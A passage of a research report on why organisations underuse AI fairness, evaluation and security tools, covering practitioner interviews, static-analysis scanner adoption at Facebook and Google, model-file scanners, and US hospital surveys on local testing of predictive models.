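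Deng and colleagues suggest adding checklists, industry-specific examples and warnings about common mistakes, but they didn't test these ideas. A warning that appeared whenever someone deleted a sensitive feature would at least come at the right moment, though Balayn and colleagues observe that practitioners don't always heed the warnings already in Fairlearn. Industry-specific examples might help by giving people who are going to copy an example a more suitable one.

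Design may matter just as much for evaluation frameworks, although their error rate can't be estimated from fairness trials. Inspect selects a grader by default, so users can get a plausible score without having chosen the grader themselves. Copying a tutorial carries a similar risk.

In Balayn and colleagues' study, half of the participants who had learned about fairness measures mainly through code looked at all the measures without reflecting on what they meant. All ten who had learned through contact with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines judged measures by whether they suited the task. The contact may not explain this difference, since people who seek it out may be more thoughtful anyway. Four participants had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits, but none of them raised any harms during the interview.

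Participants did start to think about whether a measure suited the task when the interviewers asked them about particular cases. One said that the interviewer's mention of proxies had made them realise that protecting some variables doesn't completely remove bias. Seven of Deng and colleagues' participants had missed this point. Balayn and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't check whether the lesson lasted.

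## What people inside organisations say stops them

Outside a trial, someone has to take on the testing, get the data and have the authority to act on the result. Public code shows little about this, so researchers have mostly relied on interviews. The people they interviewed tend to build AI products or audit other people's. None of the main studies focuses on organisations that, like the retailer, bought a finished product.

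### Work that nobody assigned

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed a broader group of 267 practitioners. Most interviewees said their employers didn't generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it in their own time. In the survey, 21% said their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, while 36% answered "not at all".

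The teams looked for security risks in advance but investigated fairness mainly when customers complained. One engineer said you release the model and find out about unfairness "if someone raises hell online". Waiting for complaints works better when users can see the error, such as an image captioner calling a female doctor a nurse. A rejected job applicant can't see how the software treated other applicants, so a retailer that waits for complaints may never receive one.

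Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected they might have missed some, so confidence in the products doesn't explain the lack of testing.

Auditing also requires someone who knows what to look for, who may not be a data scientist. A technical director told the researchers that for essay-marking software, the groups to compare might be native and non-native English speakers, rather than the usual groups based on sex and ethnicity. A developer on another team recalled complaints that their product kept misidentifying celebrities from certain countries. More photographs would have helped, but nobody on the team knew what the celebrities looked like.

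For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners at major companies that develop or use AI about how company culture and structure help or hinder responsible AI work. Schiff et al. (2024) found that difficulties persisted when they interviewed 34 people involved in AI ethics auditing across seven countries, who described shortages of staff and money and competing demands from different departments. At the retailer, those departments would probably include recruitment, purchasing, legal and IT, and each could reasonably assume that another was responsible for the hiring software.

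*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews held in 2025 with 19 practitioners who build products on language models. Ten described having to lobby for testing within their organisations. A designer of voice systems for cars explained that early projects compete for internal funding, so tests with users matter only if they help the project win it. This makes it hard to justify a test that might embarrass the project.

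### The missing labels

Suppose the retailer's analyst wants the impact ratio for last year's applicants, but the file contains only names, addresses and outcomes. Without a record of anyone's sex, a fairness toolkit has no groups to compare. There are a few ways to proceed, but all have problems.

The analyst could start asking applicants. That would help next year, provided enough people answered, but last year's applicants have gone. Some organisations can't ask. School policies and a federal privacy law, for example, typically prohibit companies that make software for American schoolchildren from collecting such details. Where asking is legal, the organisation takes on the risk of a leak. Researchers have proposed encryption schemes that would restrict the data to audits, but Holstein and colleagues' interviewees thought much of the difficulty would be convincing policymakers and others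 that the schemes were secure.

Another option is to use figures for a whole area or institution, but these may not match the group being audited. Half the residents of the town where the retailer has its shops might be women, but people don't apply for jobs at random, so the share among applicants could differ. A practitioner who worked on tutoring software had run into this problem. The team might know a school's demographics without knowing that only the gifted pupils, or only those in remedial classes, used the product.

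An analyst could also guess people's demographics from other data. A data scientist at a company that automates hiring told the researchers about a tool that estimated each applicant's sex and ethnicity from their name and internet address. The tool was buggy, and the team decided not to use it.

They were probably right, because even random errors can conceal a difference between groups. In the retailer's case, the model selected 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose the analyst guesses each person's sex and is wrong one time in five. The 100 people labelled as men are then really 80 men and 20 women, and at the true selection rates the model picked 24 + 4.2 = 28.2 of them on average. The 100 people labelled as women are 80 women and 20 men, of whom it picked 16.8 + 6 = 22.8. The ratio becomes:

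0.228 / 0.282 = 0.81

The retailer now passes the four-fifths rule, although the model hasn't changed. If the guesses were less accurate for some names than for others, the ratio could be too high or too low.

The teams that tried to audit with figures for areas or institutions quickly gave up, citing a lack of time and money. One team called it "a fairly intimidating research problem". Problems with data can easily make an audit take more time and money than a team has. A company with enough staff might find a statistical method that handles uncertain labels, but an analyst with only an afternoon to spare will go back to other work.

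If the vendor holds the records, the deployer cannot start an audit without the vendor's cooperation, and a simpler toolkit or a training course would not change that.

### Plenty of tools, and auditors who build their own

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations in North America and Europe about which audit tools they used. Their paper, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, also catalogues 435 tools by the stage of an audit at which someone might need them. In an earlier version of the catalogue, with 390 tools, nearly half were for setting or managing standards and about 30% were for measuring a system's performance. Only about one in nine helped auditors discover harms worth investigating, and two tools helped them communicate the results.

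The largest category is less practical than its name suggests. It includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, as well as dozens of checklists. Only 8% of its tools came with any code or data, and an organisation that downloads a statement of principles still has all the practical work to do.

Many interviewees had adapted general-purpose software or built their own tools. A journalist described writing programs to collect data from websites, then rewriting them whenever they broke. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a database meant and how to combine them. Toolmakers had concentrated on the final calculation, which is a fairly small part of the job, and Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed to help auditors manage or process their data.

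Researchers had already noticed other ways that tools fit poorly with daily work. Lee and Singh's *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021) compared open-source toolkits with what practitioners needed and found problems with compatibility, integration with other tools, documentation and support. Some of these are easy to fix, for example with better instructions, but even perfect instructions would not help the government auditor who couldn't make sense of the column names.

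Several of Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees also wanted someone to tell them what counts as a good audit. An auditor at a campaign group said that even with a legal standard in mind, it was unclear which measurements would show whether a system met it. An employee of a large technology company wanted regulators to issue guidance in three layers: a legal minimum in plain language, technically feasible ways to meet it, and best practice for organisations that want to do more. Others complained that the available checklists were vague or covered little besides fairness. One government interviewee said their team had to find several open-source tools and piece them together, which itself takes expertise.

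Madaio and colleagues designed Microsoft's fairness checklist with practitioners so that it would suit their working conditions. Many of the other frameworks in the catalogue showed no obvious sign that their makers had consulted practitioners. But even a checklist designed with practitioners is useful only if they have the time and authority to carry out the tasks on it.

Some auditors left tools unused because they didn't trust them. One at a startup doubted that some of the methods in monitoring and validation tools were valid. The most popular performance tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. They cite critics who consider its results easy to misuse. An organisation that examines a tool and rejects it for such reasons counts as a non-user, although it may be acting more responsibly than one that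 runs the tool and believes the results.

Most of the interviewees didn't work for deployers, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to them. About 15 worked for universities, research institutes, campaign groups or newsrooms, where they would normally audit someone else's system. About ten worked for government agencies, two or three for law or consulting firms, and only eight for technology companies. A bank with its own credit model, for example, doesn't need to collect data from websites. The complaints about standards and messy data seem more likely to apply, since a bank's databases can be as confusing as a government's.

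Ojewale and colleagues report that 62% of the 152 auditors surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) used existing software such as AI Fairness 360, although only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Auditors are more likely than a retailer's analyst to know about the software, but the result does suggest that someone with time to learn the toolkits can use them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study lists two major obstacles, the cost of an audit and the company's willingness to be audited, and even a perfect toolkit would do little to change the second.

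### Teams that build on somebody else's model

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who were closer to ordinary deployers. Most worked on products that sent text to another company's language model over a paid connection and got a reply. They could rewrite the instructions sent with each request, but they couldn't retrain the model. Their products included a system that writes up doctors' conversations with patients, a legal research tool and an assistant for a company's own staff.

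Twelve of the 19 began with what they called "vibe checks", trying out the product to see whether the answers seemed right. Some of these checks were quite orderly. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, recorded the replies in a large spreadsheet and scored each on whether it sounded like a real person. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 consulted experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers.

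Thirteen had tried automated tests, with little satisfaction. Some looked at public rankings to narrow their choice of model, but none reported running a full suite of standard tests on a product, and one called such tests "bordering on useless". The available tests may also be in the wrong language. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper based on the same interviews and catalogue as Ojewale and colleagues' study, criticises evaluation tools for often working in only one language and ignoring context.

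Evaluation frameworks can run a team's own questions instead, but one interviewee said that learning a new framework often took more effort than it was worth, and that the frameworks they found were academic and hadn't been tested on a product. Grading answers with a language model is a standard feature of such frameworks, but only three of the 19 interviewees did this. Another rejected it because they couldn't trace how the model arrived at its grades.

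Funding alone doesn't get organisations to use audit tools. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort, and only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a sensible response to language models and think researchers should support them rather than try to replace them. This is convincing at the start of a project, because somebody has to read a few dozen answers before anyone can write down what a good answer looks like. One data scientist used informal prompting to decide what to look for, then generated a larger set of responses under different settings and asked users to rate them.

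Manual checks are much less suited to finding rare errors. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and one interviewee spoke of a system that worked "two times in five". Anyone who asks such a system five questions will almost certainly notice. Now suppose that a shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy one time in 20. An employee who asks about refunds once has a 5% chance of seeing the mistake. To have a 95% chance, assuming each answer is independent of the others, the employee would have to ask about 60 times:

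1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

Nobody will test a chatbot by hand on refunds, deliveries and warranties after every change. One engineer said internal testers already found the work boring and slow. A framework like Inspect would be most useful for this job, but the teams that rely on vibe checks don't use one.

### What a deployer can test from outside

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat, when the policy allows 30. The chatbot searches the shop's documents for a relevant passage and passes it to a language model with some instructions. The document might be out of date, the search might have found the wrong passage, the instructions might be unclear, or the model might have misread a correct passage.

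A team that built the chatbot on a bought-in model can work through these possibilities without access to the model's internals. It first checks the passage the search returned. If the passage is wrong, the model didn't cause the error. Otherwise, the team can reword the instructions and ask the question again several times, and if that fails, try another model. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect, because teams that change everything at once can't tell what helped.

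A shop that bought its whole chatbot from a vendor may see only the questions and the answers. It can still test the chatbot by preparing a list of questions with correct answers, asking each one repeatedly and counting the errors. The count is enough to compare two products before buying one, or to complain about the one it has. But the shop can't find the cause of the errors, and it depends on the vendor to fix them.

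The shop also depends on the vendor to announce changes. Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees reported that the organisations behind AI systems often left out or only partly disclosed important details, including which version of a model was in use. If the vendor switches models in March without saying so, the shop's February results describe a product it no longer has. Rerunning an automated set of questions takes little effort, but somebody has to know when to do it or run the tests on a schedule.

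Some organisations could avoid this dependence by running a model on their own computers, but not all have the equipment. A data scientist who worked on content moderation said in 2025 that no municipality had hardware capable of running language models. The smaller models available now may run on less powerful hardware, but paying a vendor will still be cheaper for most organisations.

### A bad score and no plan

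Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues attribute this largely to the number of interacting parts in a product built on a language model. One designer said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to improve if you don't know what caused it. User complaints can be just as hard to act on. When a woman who tested a training chatbot called it patronising, the team believed her but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, the length of its answers or something else.

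Other stories in the same interviews are more about authority. At a company that makes case management software, designers, product managers and engineers couldn't agree on what to measure. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support the chatbot's answers, because it was the measure they "were rejecting the least". The employee who had organised the discussion then asked what would happen if the score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that the developers would watch for trends. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied.

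With a better diagnostic tool, that company might have learned why its score was 0.5, but not who had the power to take the product off the market. Another interviewee said that when test results arrive late in development, everyone agrees to release the product anyway and deal with the problem later, and then nobody pays for the repair. Auditors have the same complaint. In the survey of 152, more than 65% said that the organisations they audited had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

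People who have seen test results ignored a few times have a good reason to stop testing. A test takes hours whatever it finds, and it brings no benefit if nobody will act on the result. On this account, people lack time to test partly because managers could make the time but don't see what they would gain from it.

A few teams reported doing better. One listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, turned them into product requirements and tied every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed. Another argued for having the testing software ready before building any features. These are the teams' own accounts, with no comparison group, and both methods are easier for a company that designs its product than for one that buys it. The nearest equivalent for the retailer would be to agree with the vendor on an acceptable result before signing the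 contract.

### Who agreed to be interviewed

Holstein and colleagues looked for interviewees partly by contacting teams whose products had been described as biased in news stories. They acknowledge that the people they interviewed may have been unusually motivated. The obstacles these people described therefore stop even those who are willing to work on fairness. In an organisation where nobody cares about fairness, nobody would mention the missing labels because nobody would have looked for them.

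The studies probably understate how much fear stops people. Many of Holstein and colleagues' contacts worried that the press would learn their company's name or that they would reveal trade secrets, and contacts often declined interviews for such reasons. Those who did talk only occasionally mentioned legal worries. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that organisations frequently asked about their liability for audit work and that this was a major reason to hire an outsider. Teams that had given up on formal testing altogether would have the most informative reasons, but van der Maden and colleagues, who recruited mostly through professional networks, social media and conferences, concede that they may have missed such teams.

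Much of the evidence also comes from a small number of employers. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees worked for ten companies and Nahar and colleagues' for one. The review *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) lists another study whose 33 participants came from three organisations. Problems that recur across all these studies are unlikely to be peculiar to one company, but most of the companies are technology companies, so the findings may not apply to, for example, a chain of shops with two data analysts.

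People may not know, or may not admit, why they don't test. "We had no time" is easier to tell an interviewer than "we didn't want to find out". Accounts of particular events therefore deserve more trust than general explanations. The hiring company's abandoned SETHtimator is good evidence that missing labels can stop an audit, because the team had already put in the work and had little reason to invent the obstacle. In the trials, practitioners who received both data and time still struggled to choose a suitable measure, so people who blame only their workload may be underestimating how much they would need to learn.

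Statements about what would help are the least reliable. Holstein and colleagues asked survey respondents about seven kinds of tool that researchers might build, from guides for collecting data to methods for auditing without individual group labels. Between 52% and 70% of those asked rated each one very or extremely useful. But rating a proposed tool highly didn't commit respondents to using it, and many of them worked on teams that gave fairness no priority at all.

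## How developers respond to security scanners

A software company can count how many of a tool's warnings its programmers act on, instead of asking them whether they would use the tool. Engineers at Facebook and Google have published such counts for programs that search code for errors, including security holes. Facebook's counts are especially useful for judging whether poor fit with daily work stops people from using a tool, because the company kept the tool and changed how it delivered the warnings.

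These programs use static analysis, which examines code without running it. At both companies, programmers submit changes to the shared code for code review, in which a colleague reads and comments on each change before it goes in. A scanner can run at that point and post its warnings beside the colleague's comments. It can also run overnight on all the code and produce a list of warnings.

### The same scanner, delivered two ways

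*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes two ways of using a scanner called Infer. At first, Infer ran every night on all the code for Facebook's Android app. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none. The team then switched to running Infer during code review, and programmers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported. The analysis and its false alarm rate, which the team believed was below 20%, hadn't changed.

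The programmers explained that a report about old code forced them to stop their current work and turn to a different problem, whereas someone in the middle of a code review is already thinking about the code. The nightly reports could also go to the wrong person, since whoever caused the problem might have left the company. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) adds that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so an important alert gets lost among trivial ones.

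The gap is far too wide to be chance, but timing may not explain all of it. During code review, Infer reported only problems that the new change introduced. The nightly run also covered code already in use, where people had probably already found the worst bugs. Google found a similar difference when it surveyed its programmers for *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). They thought 74% of the problems flagged while they were building a program were real, compared with 21% of those found in code they had already submitted. Code review also adds social pressure. At Google, reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, including the automated ones.

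Programmers ignored the list of alarms from Infer's scans of the whole codebase, but such a list can still be useful if reading it is somebody's job. Facebook has another scanner, Zoncolan, that looks for security and privacy holes. Security engineers sort through its full list of alarms and send the product teams instructions for repairs. Over six months, this process caught 122 severe problems, while scans during code review caught 211.

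### Good timing was not enough at Google

Google tried three times to get its engineers to use a scanner called FindBugs. In 2006 it set up a dashboard of results from nightly scans. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard.

In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing warnings from FindBugs, a static analysis tool. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Engineers fixed few warnings even in a week set aside for the task, so a lack of time can't fully explain why warnings are ignored.

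Google then posted FindBugs warnings during code review, much as Facebook later did with Infer. Google's attempt failed too, and it dropped the arrangement in 2011. False alarms had made programmers lose confidence in the tool, and colleagues working on the same code saw different results because each person could adjust the settings.

Its replacement, Tricorder, also works during code review but has much stricter rules about which warnings to show. Google treats any warning that nobody acts on as a false alarm, even if it is correct. One check, for example, correctly flagged misuse of a function, but about once a week somebody reported the warning as a mistake. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the message to explain what the function accepts.

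Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. If the "Not useful" clicks for a check exceed about 10%, the team turns the check off until its creator improves it. The lead author admits choosing this limit somewhat arbitrarily. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

These figures are impressive partly because Google removes the warnings people dislike. It also requires every check shown in code review to be easy to understand and to include guidance on how to fix the problem. Adding an audit tool to code review wouldn't necessarily work as well, since its findings might not meet those requirements.

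*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reported similar complaints from interviews with 20 developers. Fifteen described problems with how the tools fit into their work, and one said that "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it". More had trouble understanding the results (19) or adjusting the tools to their needs (17). Some wanted the scanner to run constantly in the background, while others preferred to get warnings when they built the program. All 20 had used such tools, so the study can't show how many developers don't know the tools exist.

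Poor fit matters, but people also ignore well-timed warnings that they don't trust or understand. Both company accounts come from the makers of the scanners, who work at firms that can afford teams to maintain the scanners. The results are more relevant to a bank that writes its own software than to a retailer that bought its hiring software and has no code to review.

### When most alarms are false

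False alarms are a particular problem when a scanner is looking for something rare. Suppose a bank has collected 10,000 model files, and ten of them are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It therefore raises nine true alarms, along with about 100 false ones from the 9,990 clean files. The share of alarms that are real is:

9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.08

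Only about one alarm in 12 is real. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 36 hours, including 33 spent on harmless files.

| Clean files wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Catching all ten malicious files instead of nine would raise the share in the middle row only to 9%. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more.

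Google's 10% standard would require switching off even the most accurate scanner in the table, but it is too strict for malicious files because a single one could steal the bank's passwords. Facebook likewise tolerates more false alarms from its security scanner than from its other checks. The bank would be sensible to investigate all 109 alarms, but it needs someone who can spend a week on them and stay alert after a dozen harmless files in a row.

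### How accurate are scanners of model files?

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. They found that 9.3% contained Pickle files, which can run code when someone loads the model. Hugging Face had labelled 8,859 of these files: 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. A company could easily investigate the 21 unsafe files but is much less likely to investigate the 2,998 labelled "caution", about a third of all the labelled Pickle files. People who often see that label may also stop noticing it.

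The researchers also tested PickleScan, an open scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 models they classed as harmless. It wrongly flagged 177 of them, or 25%. This rate isn't an estimate for all models, because the sample seems to consist of 685 files that Hugging Face hadn't labelled and 21 it had marked unsafe. If so, the researchers classed all 21 of those files as harmless.

Their own scanner, DITTO, looks at how a file uses the code it calls, whereas most scanners react only to the code's name. In tests it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but on the bank's 10,000 files DITTO would still raise about 70 false alarms and ten true ones. Alarms in the test were much more likely to be real because nearly 9% of the test models were malicious, compared with 0.1% of the bank's.

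Some scanners often fail to reach a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) compared three open scanners on 135 kinds of artificial model file, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. The researchers work for eBay and became interested in the subject through a system that scans models for use in production.

| Scanner | Malicious files caught (of 70) | Harmless files flagged (of 65) | No verdict (of 135) | Typical time per file |
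|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 | 1 second |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 | under 0.1 seconds |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 | 14 seconds |

ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only half of the files. ModelAudit flagged nearly every file, including all the malicious ones. Running all three scanners and investigating any alarm was no better than running ModelAudit alone. Lan and colleagues point out that some of these false alarms could still be useful, because the harmless files contained features an attacker could have misused. These rates come from files built for a test and may differ for ordinary downloads.

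Running any of the three scanners takes few resources. Most of the effort goes into deciding what to do about a warning that is probably false, or about a file with no verdict. A team can block all such files, which annoys its data scientists, or let them through, which makes the scanner less useful.

### Attacks that few people expected

A deployer that doesn't expect an attack will do none of this work. Studies from 2020 to 2023 asked practitioners about threats beyond malicious files, including tampering with training data, designing inputs that fool a model, and copying a model by querying it repeatedly.

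Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Many were deployers, such as banks, healthcare organisations and a food processor. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 were not securing their machine learning systems and said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst called attacks on machine learning systems "futuristic" and worried more about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Ten bought machine learning as an online service, and a respondent at one of these expected the provider to take care of security.

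*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners, half of whom thought an attack on their AI systems in the coming year was unlikely or very unlikely. They weren't necessarily wrong. Seventeen per cent of those surveyed said that someone had already got around one of their systems, but only five people described what the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning, and some of those cases may have been accidents.

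Organisations had more protective measures in place if they had experienced an incident, thought one was likely or had used AI for longer. If money were the main obstacle, larger companies should have had more protection, but the researchers found no significant link with company size. This is only weak evidence against cost, because the measures included cheap ones such as documentation. The survey suggests that people may not think the danger justifies the effort, a reason for non-use that is missing from the five usual explanations.

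Other developers had never considered that their models could be attacked. Mink, Kaur and colleagues recruited 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023) without telling them that the interview was about security. Nearly half hadn't heard of attacks on machine learning models, and only one had tested a model for weaknesses to them. None knew of any ready-made defence tools, so poor fit can't explain why they didn't use them.

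Responsibility for protecting models was also unclear. Several participants assumed that the security team would do it, but one who worked in banking said their team had never worked on a project with the security team. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study by Boenisch and colleagues that attributed low awareness to employers prioritising working features over security.

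Many of Mink and colleagues' participants wanted defences built into the software libraries and cloud services they already used. A built-in check that runs automatically can protect someone who doesn't know it is needed.

### When the hosting site does the scanning

Hugging Face has done something similar for malicious files. Besides running its own scans, it checks public repositories with Guardian, a commercial scanner from Protect AI. Guardian had checked 4.47 million model versions by April 2025, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. In October 2025 the malware-checking service VirusTotal announced that its results would also appear on Hugging Face's pages, where people can see them before downloading a file (VirusTotal, 2025).

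Because Hugging Face decides to scan, the bank no longer has to know that scanners exist, choose one or learn to run it. The bank only has to decide whether to heed the label, which appears while somebody is choosing a model and can easily pick another.

But people can download a model with a line of code and never open its web page. Protect AI reported in about 2024 that people who did this received no warning about flagged files, although Hugging Face may have changed that since. The bank could have its own software block flagged files automatically, but someone would have to decide whether to block those marked "caution".

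Combining scanners can make false alarms more common. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners gives a file. If four scanners each independently flagged 1% of clean files by mistake, about 4% would carry a warning. The study also found "Safe" labels on files that none of the scanners could properly assess, so the label doesn't guarantee that a file is safe.

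Protect AI counted 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. These figures don't separate malicious files from suspicious ones. They also don't show how many people chose a different model after seeing a warning, which would be the closest equivalent to Facebook's repair rate. Hugging Face has clearly increased scanning, but it is harder to say how much this has changed people's choices.

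Changing the file format may do more than either. Safetensors, a newer format, stores a model's data without instructions that run on loading. More than 90% of the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues examined had no Pickle files. A bank that refused Pickle files would have no Pickle alarms to investigate, though it would have to give up some models. Many teams could find a substitute. Another option is to load Pickle files with software that permits only approved operations, but one such program, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its makers' own evaluation.

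Scanning by a hosting site also has a narrow purpose. It can't show whether the retailer's hiring software treats women fairly, and it doesn't cover a model that the vendor keeps on its own servers.

### When there is no obvious repair

Scanners that test a running language model, such as NVIDIA's garak, produce findings that are harder to act on than warnings about code or malicious files. A code warning usually points to a particular line, and a team that finds a malicious file can delete it.

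Suppose the scanner garak reports that a shop's chatbot revealed private information in 12 of 840 responses. Somebody first has to read those 12, because the program that judges the responses makes mistakes. If it wrongly failed 1% of acceptable responses, a chatbot that revealed nothing private would still get about eight failures. If the 12 are real, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and any change to the chatbot's filters, instructions or model might make other answers worse. The shop would have to rerun both the scan and its ordinary tests to check.

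In 2020, Kumar and colleagues found no clear guidelines for repairing a vulnerable model, or for checking that the repaired version works as well as the original and no longer has the weakness. When users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, the company took it offline, but a bank can't easily do that with a model it needs every day. Repairs can also make a model less accurate. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study said a bank would not accept that because it would lose money.

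Facebook's experience suggests that programmers fix a smaller share of problems when the problems are harder. Infer also checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Programmers fixed about 50% of these, compared with more than 70% of the problems found by its earlier checks, even though they said they appreciated the warnings. They had written the code and could change it. The fix rate could well be lower for a chatbot built on another company's model, since most of the practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed struggled to act on test results.

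Running garak automatically before each release would probably get more people to read its results, since good timing helps with any kind of software, but it might not lead to many more repairs. If the same 12 failures appear for several releases and the team hasn't agreed how to respond, it might start to ignore the scan, as Google's programmers did with FindBugs.

A team can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which results would stop a release and who has the power to stop it. At Facebook, the security engineer on duty can block a change that Zoncolan flags. A shop that bought its chatbot can't block code changes, but it can refuse to renew the contract.

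## What surveys of organisations report

Facebook could count repairs because it ran the scanner and owned the code. Few deployers publish such records, so researchers mostly have to ask them whether they test their models. The best surveys cover American hospitals. Hospitals use models on real patients, and most get at least some of those models from a vendor, so they resemble the retailer more closely than most of the software teams in earlier studies do.

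### How many hospitals test

Each year the American Hospital Association sends a questionnaire about information technology to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the subject complete it. One question is what share of its predictive models the hospital has evaluated on its own data. Such a model might estimate a patient's risk of developing sepsis or missing an appointment. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* calls this local testing essential, because results from a general dataset don't show how well a model works at a particular hospital.

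*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey of hospitals for the US government, which helps fund the survey. In 2024, 2,253 general hospitals responded, a response rate of 51%. Among those using predictive AI, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% had tested at least a few for bias.

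| Type of local testing | All or most models, 2023 | Some or few models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| Checks after introduction | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% |

The share of hospitals reported as testing for bias depends on whether partial testing counts. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reported for the University of Minnesota that fewer than half of hospitals had tested for bias in 2023 (44% in the table). Including hospitals that had tested only some or a few of their models raises the figure to 73%. The stricter count is more useful to a patient, who needs the hospital to have tested the model it is using on her.

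Few hospitals said they had tested none of their models. For bias, 74% had tested at least a few and 21% answered "don't know", which leaves about 5% that had tested none. Some of the "don't know" hospitals probably hadn't tested any either. If none of them had, the share that had tested none would be about 26%.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 answers to see whether the same hospitals did all three kinds of testing. They included hospitals whose models weren't built into their patient-record software, so their rates are slightly lower. About 47% did all three for most or all of their models, 21% did one or two that widely, and 33% did none. Hospitals with a testing routine evidently tend to apply it to everything, which suggests that setting up the routine is harder than running any one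 test. Missing labels may be less of a problem for hospitals than for the retailer, because patients' records normally include their age and sex.

### Which hospitals test least

Independent hospitals were much less likely to test their models than hospitals that belonged to a group. The next table shows the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models in 2024.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Checks after introduction |
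|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Market-leading record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other record software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and group members is 35 percentage points, compared with nine between small and large hospitals. Group members also account for nearly all the recent progress. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of group members testing most of their models for bias rose from 46% to 62%, while the share of independent hospitals rose from 30% to 31%.

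A hospital group can hire one team to test a model and share the results with all its hospitals, while an independent hospital has to find the people and money itself. The figures are therefore consistent with both cost and lack of expertise as explanations, and they suggest that being able to share the work matters more than being large.

Other differences between the hospitals could explain these results, because Chang and colleagues didn't adjust for them. For example, independent hospitals may also be more likely to use the less common record software. Managers at a group's head office may also make the same decision for dozens of hospitals. The survey counts each hospital separately, which could exaggerate how widespread the improvement is.

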